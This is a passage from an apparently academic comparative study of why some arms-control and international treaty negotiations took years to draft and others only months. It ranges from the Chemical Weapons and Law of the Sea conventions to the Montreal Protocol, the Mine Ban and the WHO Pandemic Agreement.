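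The timing does not prove that the two powers' decisions were the only cause. East-West relations were also improving, and Iraq's chemical attacks made a ban look more urgent. Moss mainly credits political change inside the Soviet Union, and events up to 1987 fit that view well. After that, the main obstacles were more often American.

One of these was what to do with the last weapons. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord under which both countries would stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. Each would cut to 500 tonnes within eight years of the worldwide treaty taking effect, and a special conference would then decide whether they should destroy the rest. The accord committed the two largest owners to deep cuts, which no worldwide treaty could have achieved without those two countries. But it also left them a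 possible reserve that they expected other states to do without. France had argued for a "security stock" too, and at one point the American government had considered asking to keep producing weapons after the treaty took effect.

On 13 May 1991, a few weeks after the Gulf War, Bush dropped the plan to keep a reserve of chemical weapons. He renounced their use for any reason, including retaliation, from the day the treaty took effect, and committed the United States to destroy all its stocks within ten years of that date (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also called for a target date and proposed that the Conference stay in continuous session if necessary. He wanted to finish the treaty within twelve months (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, GovInfo, 1991).

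After Moscow accepted inspections without a right of refusal, the United States became more cautious about them. Officials in Washington worried that inspectors would learn American secrets, such as the materials in stealth aircraft. Britain had meanwhile carried out six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites and worked out ways to protect secrets during a visit. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed inspection rules with more safeguards for the inspected state. Some critics saw the proposal as a retreat from "anytime, anywhere", the slogan for the American approach since 1984, but it became the basis of the final rules. A good part of the time between 1987 and 1992 therefore went into making challenge inspection acceptable to the United States, which had first demanded it.

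### Why the annexes are so long

The Biological Weapons Convention takes up less than four pages in one standard collection. Kenyon counts 27 pages of articles and 76 pages of annexes in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of the extra length comes from the problems of checking civilian factories and destroying existing weapons.

Civilian factories posed a problem because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial goods. The plastics industry uses large amounts of phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for printing inks, can be converted directly into mustard gas, and Iraq obtained about 500 tons of it in 1983. A list of banned substances would either have crippled industry or left out new poisons. The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for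 a permitted use and its type and amount fit that use.

But inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so they needed lists of chemicals and amounts. The annexes provide these, sorting the chemicals by risk, as Sweden had proposed in the mid-1980s.

| Group | Examples | When a state must declare a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and ingredients with almost no peaceful use | Nerve agents, mustard gas | Always; one small facility per country may make up to a tonne a year in total |
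| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited civilian uses | Thiodiglycol | Above one tonne a year for many ingredients, and much less for the most dangerous chemicals |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes of production a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

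A factory that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink, for example, has to report it. Delegates argued over every part of this scheme. They considered and rejected a fourth list, and discussed whether to track particular production processes instead. They also had to decide how often inspectors could visit a plant and how precisely a company had to report its output. Industry associations joined informal meetings from the late 1980s and were more helpful than many governments had expected, partly because chemical companies did not want the public to link them with poison gas.

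Negotiators also had to agree on how existing stocks would be destroyed. If one owner destroyed its weapons faster than the other, it would be at a disadvantage for some years, so the annexes had to set the order of destruction. They also had to cover how inspectors would seal the stores, watch the destruction plants and make sure closed factories stayed closed. In February 1992, when the talks were nearly finished, Russia announced that it could not destroy its inherited stocks within ten years and wanted to convert some factories to civilian use. Within about four months, delegates had agreed on a destruction schedule with a slower start and a faster finish, and on strict conditions for any extension or conversion.

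This technical work would have taken several years even if the two powers had agreed on everything in 1984. Some of it could hardly have started earlier, because delegates turned to the details of industrial inspection mainly after the Soviet change of 1987. The drafting and the waiting overlapped, so the twelve years can't be divided neatly between them. As a rough estimate, waiting accounts for most of the time up to 1987. From then until May 1991, delegates did a great deal of necessary drafting, but they could not have finished without a change in US policy.

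### Finishing the treaty in 1992

In March 1992, Australia showed that a complete text was possible by taking the agreed language from the rolling text and filling the gaps with its own compromises. Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the negotiating committee, followed with a working paper on 18 May and a full draft convention on 22 June. He issued a revised draft on 10 August, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992).

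Von Wagner also changed how consensus worked. Until then, any delegation could keep a provision out of the agreed text by objecting to it. According to Moss, he got the delegates to accept that the chairman's draft would stand unless they all agreed to change it. A government that disliked a clause now had to either persuade everyone else to amend it or reject the whole treaty, which few wanted to do in public.

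The device worked because most of the treaty's substance was ready. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), von Wagner wrote that on the vast majority of matters he only had to record solutions that delegates had reached or nearly reached. He thought a treaty had seemed achievable since the mid-1980s, but with real urgency only since 1991.

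Delegations still disagreed widely on the remaining issues. On challenge inspection, some wanted to give a state only a few hours to prepare for the inspectors, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal would have allowed six months. The draft set the limit at 48 hours in normal cases and 120 if the state had secrets to protect.

Under the final rules, a state sends its request to the head of the inspection organisation and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Otherwise a team flies in, and the host must bring it to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can cover equipment, switch off computers or let the team pick a sample of buildings at random, but it must make every reasonable effort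 to show that it is complying.

Governments outside the two main alliances had some influence at this stage. On 4 June a group of about a dozen, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, submitted eight papers of amendments. The ban on using riot-control agents such as tear gas in war drew largely on one of these papers. Developing countries also resented the Australia Group, a set of mostly industrialised states that coordinated limits on chemical exports, and won a promise that its members would review those limits. Delegates disputed seats on the Executive Council to the end. Its proposed size grew from about 30 members to 41, and on the last day delegates interrupted the session to try once more to settle a quarrel within the Asian group, but failed.

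The Conference met for only about six months a year before 1991, and Moss lists this among the reasons for the delay. He thinks the treaty would not have been ready before 1996 if delegates had kept to the old calendar, though that date is a guess. Longer sessions in the early 1980s would mostly have given delegates more time to repeat fixed positions, but the extra months were clearly useful once governments were ready to compromise.

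The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It could have taken effect as early as January 1995, but ratification was slower than its supporters had hoped, and Hungary deposited the required 65th ratification only on 31 October 1996. The treaty entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified it four days earlier, after a long fight in the Senate, and Russia followed in November.

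Twelve years of negotiation produced a permanent inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a treaty that 193 states have joined, according to UNODA's *Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors have watched the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, ending with the United States' in 2023. None of the three fast treaties produced anything comparable. Still, the detailed rules did not make states keep to the timetable or the ban. Russia and the United States both missed the original deadline for destroying their stockpiles by more than ten years. Two years after the treaty took effect, the United States had not declared its civilian industry. Syria used chemical weapons after joining. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first twenty-five years, although delegates had argued longest over that provision.

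### A sea conference without a draft

Until the twentieth century a coastal state controlled only a narrow belt of water, and the rest of the ocean was open to all. By mid-century, governments were claiming offshore resources and worrying about pollution and fishing fleets from distant countries (United Nations, 1998). UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on how wide the territorial sea should be. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, added a new subject by proposing that the deep seabed and its minerals should belong to humanity as a whole.

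The United States and the Soviet Union would have preferred to deal with these subjects separately. Both had large navies and cared most about passage through straits. In a 1970 resolution reproduced by the United Nations legal library, the General Assembly decided that the problems of the oceans were "closely interrelated and need to be considered as a whole". That decision gave the conference an agenda of 25 broad subjects. The preparatory committee did not produce a draft treaty. According to the United Nations (2014), delegates began the conference with a long list of issues and many competing proposals.

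| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 3–15 December 1973 | First session, in New York, on organisation |
| 20 June – 29 August 1974 | Second session, in Caracas: voting rules and statements of position |
| May 1975 | Committee chairs issue the single negotiating text |
| July 1977 | The conference's president combines the parts into one composite text |
| August 1980 | Informal draft convention |
| March 1981 | The United States announces a policy review |
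| 30 April 1982 | The conference adopts the Convention by vote |
| 10 December 1982 | Signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica |
| 28 July 1994 | The General Assembly adopts the agreement on Part XI |
| 16 November 1994 | The Convention enters into force |

The United Nations' official list of documents gives the dates of the first two sessions. Drafting took a little under eight and a half years from the opening to the vote, so "a decade or more" is right only if the count includes the preparatory committee. The sessions took up only about ninety weeks of that period, with time in between for governments to consult and for smaller groups to meet.

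### Agreement before voting

More than 160 states took part in the law of the sea conference, and developing countries had enough votes to adopt almost any text. Industrial and maritime states would probably have ignored a treaty that the majority forced on them. Evensen, a Norwegian minister, led one of the main informal groups. His lectures, *Working Methods and Procedures in the Third United Nations Conference* (1986), name three cornerstones of the procedure that dealt with this problem: consensus, the package deal, and a "gentleman's agreement" to vote only as a last resort.

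The law of the sea conference could not vote until it had formally decided that it had exhausted its efforts to reach general agreement. If the president chose, or if fifteen delegations asked, a vote on a question of substance had to wait up to ten days while the president looked for a compromise. A text then needed the support of two thirds of those voting, including a majority of all the states at the session. Buzan, in *Negotiating by Consensus*, called the conference a major international experiment in making decisions by consensus. Marotta Rangel adds that the quality of a consensus depends on the chairman's effort to find out whether anyone objects. An objection that the chairman overlooks can return when a government has to ratify.

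The main trade in the package was between coastal states and naval powers. Coastal states wanted control of fish and oil out to 200 miles. The naval powers could accept this, and a territorial sea of 12 miles, if their ships and aircraft kept the right to pass through straits. More than a hundred straits are narrow enough for 12-mile limits to cover them entirely. But even a bargain reached in 1975 could not take legal effect until delegates had also settled seabed mining, pollution, research and the rights of landlocked states.

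### The single negotiating text

After the Caracas session, delegates had too many rival proposals to compare or vote on. In 1975 they asked the chair of each of the three main committees to write a single text on that committee's subjects. Each chair listened to the delegations and wrote what seemed most likely to win general support. The chairs handed out their texts on the last day of that year's session, and the president later added a part on settling disputes. The texts were informal and committed nobody.

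The single negotiating text was almost the opposite of the rolling text in Geneva, which recorded every disagreement in brackets. It had no brackets, so a delegation that wanted different wording had to propose an amendment and find support for it. Otherwise the chair's wording stayed. In 1978 the conference tightened this rule, allowing only changes that came out of the negotiations and had widespread and substantial support. Von Wagner used much the same principle in Geneva in 1992.

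The technique gave the conference a full draft within about eighteen months of its opening, and much of that 1975 text on coastal waters stayed in the final treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and the members of the European Community claimed 200-mile fishing zones in 1976 and 1977, before the treaty was finished. But the conference needed another seven years after the 1975 draft, whereas the chemical weapons negotiators finished less than four months after their chairman's first text. A chair's draft can speed up the last stage of a negotiation, but governments still have to settle the main dispute, which at the law of the sea conference was over the deep seabed.

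### The dispute over seabed mining

Potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1970s many people expected that companies would soon mine them at a large profit. Developing countries wanted an international authority to do the mining itself and share the income. Industrial states wanted the authority only to issue licences to companies.

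In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, backed a compromise known as the parallel system. A company applying for a licence would have to survey an area large enough for two mines. The authority would give one half to the company and keep the other for developing countries or for its own mining business, the Enterprise. The Enterprise would need money and technology, which led to new disputes over who should supply them. Delegates also disagreed about how much metal seabed mines could produce, because countries such as Zambia and Zaire, which mined copper and cobalt on land, feared a fall in prices.

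Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group on financial terms from 1978. The terms took years of expert work. Nobody had mined the deep sea commercially, so delegates used a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate how each proposal would affect a mine's profits. The final terms let a company pay either a fixed share of the value of its metal, 5 per cent at first and later 12, or a smaller charge plus a large part of its profits. Under the second plan, a company would pay little if its profits were low, and the authority would earn more if the mine succeeded.

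By August 1980 most delegates expected to finish the following year. They had agreed on how the authority's council would vote, with the most sensitive decisions requiring consensus. Ronald Reagan then won the American presidential election, and in March 1981, just before the next session, his administration announced that it would review the whole draft and replaced the head of its delegation. Delegates used part of the year to settle other questions, such as the wording on boundaries between neighbouring states, but they could not complete the treaty while the conference's most powerful participant was reconsidering it. This delay of about a year was the conference's clearest case of pure waiting.

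Reagan said in January 1982 that most of the treaty was acceptable but the mining rules were not. His objections included compulsory sales of technology, limits on production and a clause that let a later conference change the mining system. Such amendments would bind every party once a large enough majority had ratified them, so the United States might have been bound by rules its Senate had never approved. According to the United Nations record of the debate, several Western states with mining companies proposed that these amendments require every party's ratification. Eleven smaller industrial states offered milder changes, and some of these went into the text, but not enough to satisfy the United States.

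After the conference had tried for eight years to avoid voting, the United States asked for a vote on 30 April 1982. The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela voted against it, for different reasons. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany were among the abstainers. Many of the states most able to mine the seabed therefore did not support the Convention.

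### Twelve more years for Part XI

The Law of the Sea Convention could take effect only a year after its sixtieth ratification. Almost all of the first sixty ratifications came from developing countries. Major industrial states stayed out because of Part XI, the section on deep-seabed mining. Without them, the new seabed authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate.

By 1990 the dispute looked less important because metal prices had been low for years, commercial mining seemed far away, and many developing countries had lost confidence in state-run enterprises. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks that year. In July 1994, less than four months before the Convention was due to take effect, the General Assembly adopted an agreement that in effect rewrote Part XI. It removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, freed states from funding the Enterprise's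 first mine, gave groups of states on the council the power to block decisions, and dropped the amendment procedure that the United States had opposed. Where the agreement and the Convention conflict, the agreement prevails.

Most industrial states then joined. The convention entered into force almost 21 years after the conference opened. Negotiators had spent much of the drafting on seabed mining rules in Part XI that governments later abandoned. If the conference had left Part XI for a separate treaty, it might have finished several years earlier. But the developing countries had agreed to a single package partly because it covered the seabed, and they might not have accepted the navigation rules otherwise.

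The long negotiation produced a nearly complete code for the oceans, with 320 articles and nine annexes. The Convention covers navigation, fishing, pollution and research, sets out how far national waters extend, and obliges states to take many of their disputes to a court or tribunal. Koh, who became president of the conference in 1981, called it a constitution for the oceans, and the United Nations still used the description forty years later. Governments still needed further treaties in 1995, on fish stocks that cross national limits, and in 2023, on wildlife in the high seas. The 1994 agreement met most of the United States' objections to the Convention, and the United States signed that agreement, but thirty years later it had still not joined the Convention.

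## Comparing negotiations to separate the possible causes

Side by side, the five treaties differ in nearly every respect that might affect how long a negotiation takes.

| | Outer Space | Seabed | Environmental Modification | Chemical Weapons | Law of the Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | About 4 years, from the first proposals for a declaration | 19 months, from Malta's proposal | 13 months of private talks | About 12 years of debate, rival drafts and private talks | 6 years in a UN committee |
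| First draft or start of talks to adoption | 6 months | 21 months | 16 months | 12½ years | Just under 8½ years |
| Adoption to entry into force | 10 months | 17 months | 22 months | 4 years 8 months | 12½ years |
| States in the negotiating body | 28 | 18, later 26 | 31 | About 40 | More than 160 |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus, with a vote as last resort |
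| Verification | Visits to bases on the Moon | Observation without entry | Complaints and a committee of experts | International inspectors | Courts and tribunals, no inspectors |
| Weapons or income at stake | No weapons in orbit yet | No nuclear weapons on the sea floor yet | Small-scale cloud seeding, mostly left legal | About 69,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and civilian industry | Fish, oil, shipping routes and expected mining income |
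| Parties today | 116 | 94 | 78 | 193 | 172 |

The table makes some explanations less likely, though it can't separate causes that mostly occur together. The slow treaties had longer preparation, so long preparation alone does not make drafting quick.

All five bodies sought consensus, so the decision rule can't explain much of the gap in drafting time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about nine times as long to draft as the Environmental Modification Convention, though it had less than a third more negotiators. The law of the sea conference took more than eight years even though it didn't have to design an inspection system, so a treaty can be slow for other reasons.

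The slow treaties also have the most members. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 172 parties to the Law of the Sea Convention, second only to the Chemical Weapons Convention among the five treaties. The Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN outer space committee's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 for the Environmental Modification Convention. These differences may have causes other than the length of the negotiations. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which gives governments a separate reason to join, and many countries have never had a reason to think about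 weapons in orbit or artificial earthquakes.

Pairs of negotiations that had a lot in common are more informative than the full set of five.

### Malta's proposal for the seabed

The Seabed Treaty and the Law of the Sea Convention both go back to Arvid Pardo's proposal of August 1967. Governments divided the subject between two bodies. According to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, the General Assembly set up a committee in December 1967 to study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes, and made it permanent in 1968. The military questions went to the Geneva disarmament committee.

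The General Assembly approved the Seabed Treaty, which covered arms, three years and four months after Pardo's proposal. The treaty on seabed resources took fourteen years and eight months. In December 1970, ten days after approving the Seabed Treaty, the Assembly adopted only a declaration of principles on resources and called a conference to write the resources treaty. That conference did not open for another three years.

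The two negotiations share a place, an origin and a period, and both superpowers took part in both. Neither East-West relations around 1970 nor the ocean floor as a subject can therefore explain the difference. But this comparison can't separate the effect of leadership from the effects of the number of countries and the stakes. In Geneva, 26 governments worked on a text from two co-chairmen. The committee on resources grew from 35 members to 91 and led to a conference of more than 160, which also had to deal with fishing, straits and pollution.

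The way each group handled coastal limits suggests that the stakes mattered more than the number of governments negotiating. The arms negotiators could set the question aside with a clause protecting every state's claims. A similar clause would have been useless in a treaty on resources, because the limits determined who owned the oil and the fish, and even two governments would have had to settle that.

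Comparing the two negotiations also helps explain when superpower leadership works. Only a few countries could have put nuclear weapons on the sea floor, so agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the matter. The two superpowers also wanted much the same thing from the law of the sea conference, but they could not push a text through because every coastal state had something to offer or withhold on fishing and navigation. The states that mattered most were those whose refusal would have made the treaty pointless, and on resources there were dozens of them. The UN's outer space committee (COPUOS) had similar trouble with the Moon's resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 took most of a decade and, by COPUOS's count, has only 17 parties.

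The delegates' bargaining style probably explains much less. *Bargaining in Arms Control Negotiations* (2009) analysed what delegates said to each other in Geneva during four phases of the Seabed Treaty talks and found only limited support for several hypotheses about how the bargaining process affected the level of agreement.

### Two promises from the 1974 summit

At the Moscow summit of July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to discuss "the most effective measures possible" on environmental warfare, in the text FAS reproduces, and promised a joint initiative on chemical weapons. The environmental warfare treaty was ready for the General Assembly's approval 29 months after the summit, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over 18 years.

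Chemical weapons even had a head start of several years in the Geneva committee. In 1973 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of the National Security Council staff, proposed them as a "possible agreement" for Nixon to raise during Brezhnev's visit to the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

This pair is the best of the three for testing the effect of superpower leadership, because both negotiations had the same two leaders, date, negotiating body and intended method. In each case the superpowers planned to talk privately and then bring a joint proposal to Geneva. If superpower sponsorship were enough to make a treaty quick, the two negotiations should have moved at roughly the same speed.

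The difference lay in what the countries would have to give up under a ban and how compliance could be checked. According to *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, by August 1974 every American agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that some restraints on environmental warfare were in the country's interest. No army had a stockpile of earthquake-causing weapons to destroy. But both countries already had chemical weapons in their arsenals, and either could have hidden thousands of shells in ordinary warehouses. The two governments therefore needed to agree on inspections on each other's territory, and they disagreed about them for more than a decade.

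East-West relations also worsened after the environmental warfare talks had ended but while the chemical weapons talks were still under way, so some of the 18 years was bad luck. A longer negotiation has more time for something to go wrong. Still, four years of talks on chemical weapons produced no joint draft, while the talks on environmental warfare produced one in thirteen months.

The quickly drafted treaty has had little visible effect. States never developed weapons that trigger natural disasters, and Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant* reports that lawyers have often called the convention a "toothless tiger" for that reason. Jarose thinks they read it too narrowly and that it also covers simpler methods, such as burning or poisoning large areas. Lawyers still disagree about the convention's central term, which suggests that the drafters saved some time by leaving it vague.

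### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Until the late 1960s governments usually treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had done. Britain suggested separating them in 1968, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons, but it changed its position in March 1971. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts in August, and the General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention on 16 December 1971.

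Drafting took 29 months counted from the British text, but less than nine counted from the Soviet change of position. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the strongest military powers each have a veto. The parties also promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which they did for another two decades.

The Geneva committee, the superpowers and the legal background were the same for biological and chemical weapons, and the General Assembly approved the biological treaty only months before the first complete draft on chemical weapons appeared. The main difference was how useful each weapon seemed to its owners. Biological weapons were slow and hard to control, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and ordered the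 destruction of the American stocks. In the same announcement, he renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, so that the United States could keep them for retaliation.

Civilian uses do not explain the difference, at least not on their own. Laboratories grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines, just as factories make phosgene for plastics. The drafters of the biological weapons treaty could ignore this overlap because they were not planning inspections. When governments later tried to add them, negotiations were slow too. A group open to all parties worked on a verification agreement from January 1995 until the summer of 2001, when the United States rejected the text. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

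That failed negotiation is one of the clearest signs that verification itself takes time to negotiate, since the basic ban had been in force for twenty years and few governments openly disputed it. But a large biotechnology industry had grown up since 1971 and many more countries took part, which may also have contributed to the failure. The lack of inspections also did harm, because the Soviet Union went on to build a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. Russia admitted this only in 1992.

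### Slow talks between the superpowers

Some treaties that the superpowers negotiated alone or almost alone took longer to draft than the Seabed Treaty, which more than twenty governments helped to write. If superpower leadership explained speed, the treaties they negotiated with few or no other governments should have been the quickest.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in October 1958. They wanted to ban all tests, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western governments insisted on visiting suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Then the three governments dropped underground tests from the treaty. They met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had finished by 25 July. The Partial Test Ban Treaty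 covers the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance.

The negotiators in the famously fast Moscow talks could build on a draft of a partial ban that the United States and Britain had submitted in August 1962. The Soviet Union had rejected that draft, but counted from its submission, drafting took about eleven months. Politics had also changed, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet leaders. Even so, the three governments had been stuck on the same question for more than four years, and they finished soon after they dropped it from the talks.

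Negotiators did not finish a treaty banning underground tests until 1996. The final round of talks took two years and eight months, which is short for a treaty with a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. Scientists had been developing and testing the seismic part of the network through the Geneva committee since the 1970s, and most of the nuclear powers had decided they could manage without further tests. India still blocked consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly for a vote. The United Nations counts 178 ratifications, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first.

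SALT II, an agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, took more than six and a half years to negotiate, from November 1972 to June 1979, even though it involved only two governments. President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the basic framework at Vladivostok in November 1974. Turning it into a treaty took another four and a half years, largely because the two sides disagreed over American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called the Backfire. Both countries had weapons in service or under development, and each wanted limits that would fall more heavily on the other. Negotiating rules for inspectors did not cause the delay, because the agreement relied mainly on satellites to count launchers. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan after the treaty was signed, and the US Senate never approved it.

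START I, which cut the same kinds of weapons instead of just capping them, took even longer. Talks opened in June 1982, broke off at the end of 1983 when American missiles arrived in Europe, resumed in 1985 and ended with a treaty in July 1991. The treaty also required inspections at missile and bomber bases. The talks took nine years, about as long as the law of the sea conference, though they involved only two governments and the conference involved more than 160.

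Its successor, New START, shows that treaties with inspections don't always take long to negotiate. American and Russian negotiators began full talks in May 2009, and their presidents signed the treaty in April 2010. Like START I, it limited existing arsenals and sent inspectors to bases. But the negotiators could adapt definitions and procedures from START I, both countries had years of experience using them, and the new limits required fairly modest reductions. New START is probably the best evidence for the value of groundwork, because the earlier treaty had already settled the most technical part.

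### Fast talks among many governments

After a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, other European countries learned of the accident partly from their own radiation detectors. Experts from about sixty countries met in Vienna on 21 July to draft a treaty requiring governments to tell one another about such accidents. A special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, nine and a half weeks after the experts started. It entered into force a month later.

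Sixty governments can write a treaty in a summer if it requires very little of them, as this one does. A government has to report an accident that may send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border, giving its time, place and nature, but it does not have to close a reactor or admit an inspector. The nuclear powers also kept the right to decide for themselves whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The experts who drafted the treaty also had guidelines from 1985 to work from.

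The Montreal Protocol required much more of governments. It committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Industry used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they were damaging the ozone layer. Governments had agreed on a general convention in March 1985, after about three years of talks, but it set no limits on CFCs. Negotiations on limits ran from December 1986 to 16 September 1987, again with about sixty countries taking part by the end.

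This case fits poorly with the idea that existing revenue makes treaties slow, since CFCs were a profitable business. The United States and the European Community also started far apart. The United States wanted deep cuts, while the Community preferred a limit on production. Several features made a compromise easier. A few industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, so agreement depended mainly on a small number of governments. DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Verification relied mostly on governments reporting their own figures.

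The drafters also left part of the work for later. The 1987 text covered eight chemicals and allowed for tighter limits in future. The United Nations lists five amendments, from London in 1990 to Kigali in 2016, and 197 parties to each of the first four. Nine and a half months is therefore the drafting time for only the first stage of a much longer process.

The Mine Ban Convention was quick because its supporters went ahead without the countries that objected. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. They began discussing an Austrian draft in February 1997, and nearly ninety governments adopted the final text in Oslo on 18 September, seven months later. Many of these governments had mines in their arsenals, but mines were cheap and armies could use other weapons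 instead.

The Oslo conference on landmines could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it could not get them. Russia and China did not join either. A separate landmine negotiation, which had ended in May 1996, required consensus. It lasted more than two years, counting preparatory meetings, and produced restrictions on mines but no ban. Because the two negotiations covered almost the same subject and period, comparing them provides some of the better evidence that requiring consensus can both slow a negotiation and weaken the resulting treaty.

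Leaving out the objectors works only if the treaty is useful without them. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers whatever Russia does, but a ban on orbiting nuclear weapons would have meant little without the Soviet Union. Even the Mine Ban's membership depends partly on what outsiders do. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states withdrew because they feared a Russian attack. In April 2026, after those withdrawals, the United Nations counted 161 parties.

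### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but it did not lead to a quick treaty. In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Talks began in February 2022, and negotiators missed their deadline of May 2024. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, about three years and three months after talks began. The United States had pulled out of the negotiations four months before the adoption.

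Even then the agreement was incomplete. The hardest subject was how to share pathogens and the resulting benefits. A country that finds a dangerous new virus is supposed to send samples and genetic data abroad quickly, so that companies can develop vaccines. Many developing countries want something definite in return, because rich countries bought most of the early Covid vaccines. The agreement aims to give the WHO rapid access to a fifth of participating manufacturers' production in a pandemic, with at least half of it donated. Governments left the details, including who must sign contracts and when, to an annex.

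Postponing the dispute allowed governments to adopt the agreement, but they cannot yet bring it into force. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, it will open for signature only after governments have adopted the annex, which they have been negotiating since July 2025. On 1 May 2026 they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly extended the talks later that month.

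Delegates met again from 14 to 18 September without reaching consensus. They were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and how an advisory group would report. The mood was calm and some agreement was emerging, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy organisation Third World Network. A few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After the November session, governments restated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature more than five years after talks began.

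The comparison with Chernobyl suggests that a disaster speeds up a treaty mainly when governments already agree on what to do about it. In 1986 they wanted earlier warnings, which cost little to provide. After Covid, they disagreed about who should receive vaccines and who should pay. Neither the deadline nor the memory of the pandemic resolved that disagreement.

### The causes that survive

The newer cases separate four possible causes better than the original five treaties do. Coding these cases requires some judgement, especially on whether the decisive states (those without which the treaty would not achieve its purpose) were already close to agreement.

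| Negotiation | Drafting time | Decisive states close at the start | Narrow scope | Light or ready-made verification | Little to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 2 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban | 7 months | Yes, among those who stayed | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Montreal Protocol | 9½ months | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New START | 11 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
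| Biological Weapons | 29 months | No, until March 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic Agreement | 39 months, without the annex | No | No | Yes | No |
| SALT II | 6½ years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| START I | 9 years | No | Yes | No | No |

Of the possible causes of quick drafting, agreement between the decisive states has the strongest support. The biological weapons talks finished within nine months of the Soviet change of position, and the test ban talks within weeks of a similar change. Inferring that governments agreed because they finished a treaty quickly would be circular. The Soviet statements of 1971 and 1987 avoid this problem because Moscow publicly announced each new position before the talks progressed.

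Drafting also goes faster when the parties have little to divide among themselves, and this is nearly as important. It explains why two governments could spend nine years negotiating over missiles while sixty needed only nine and a half weeks to agree on rules for reporting accidents. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, and it suggests that governments can settle a costly question quickly if few of them bear the main cost and industry has an alternative to sell.

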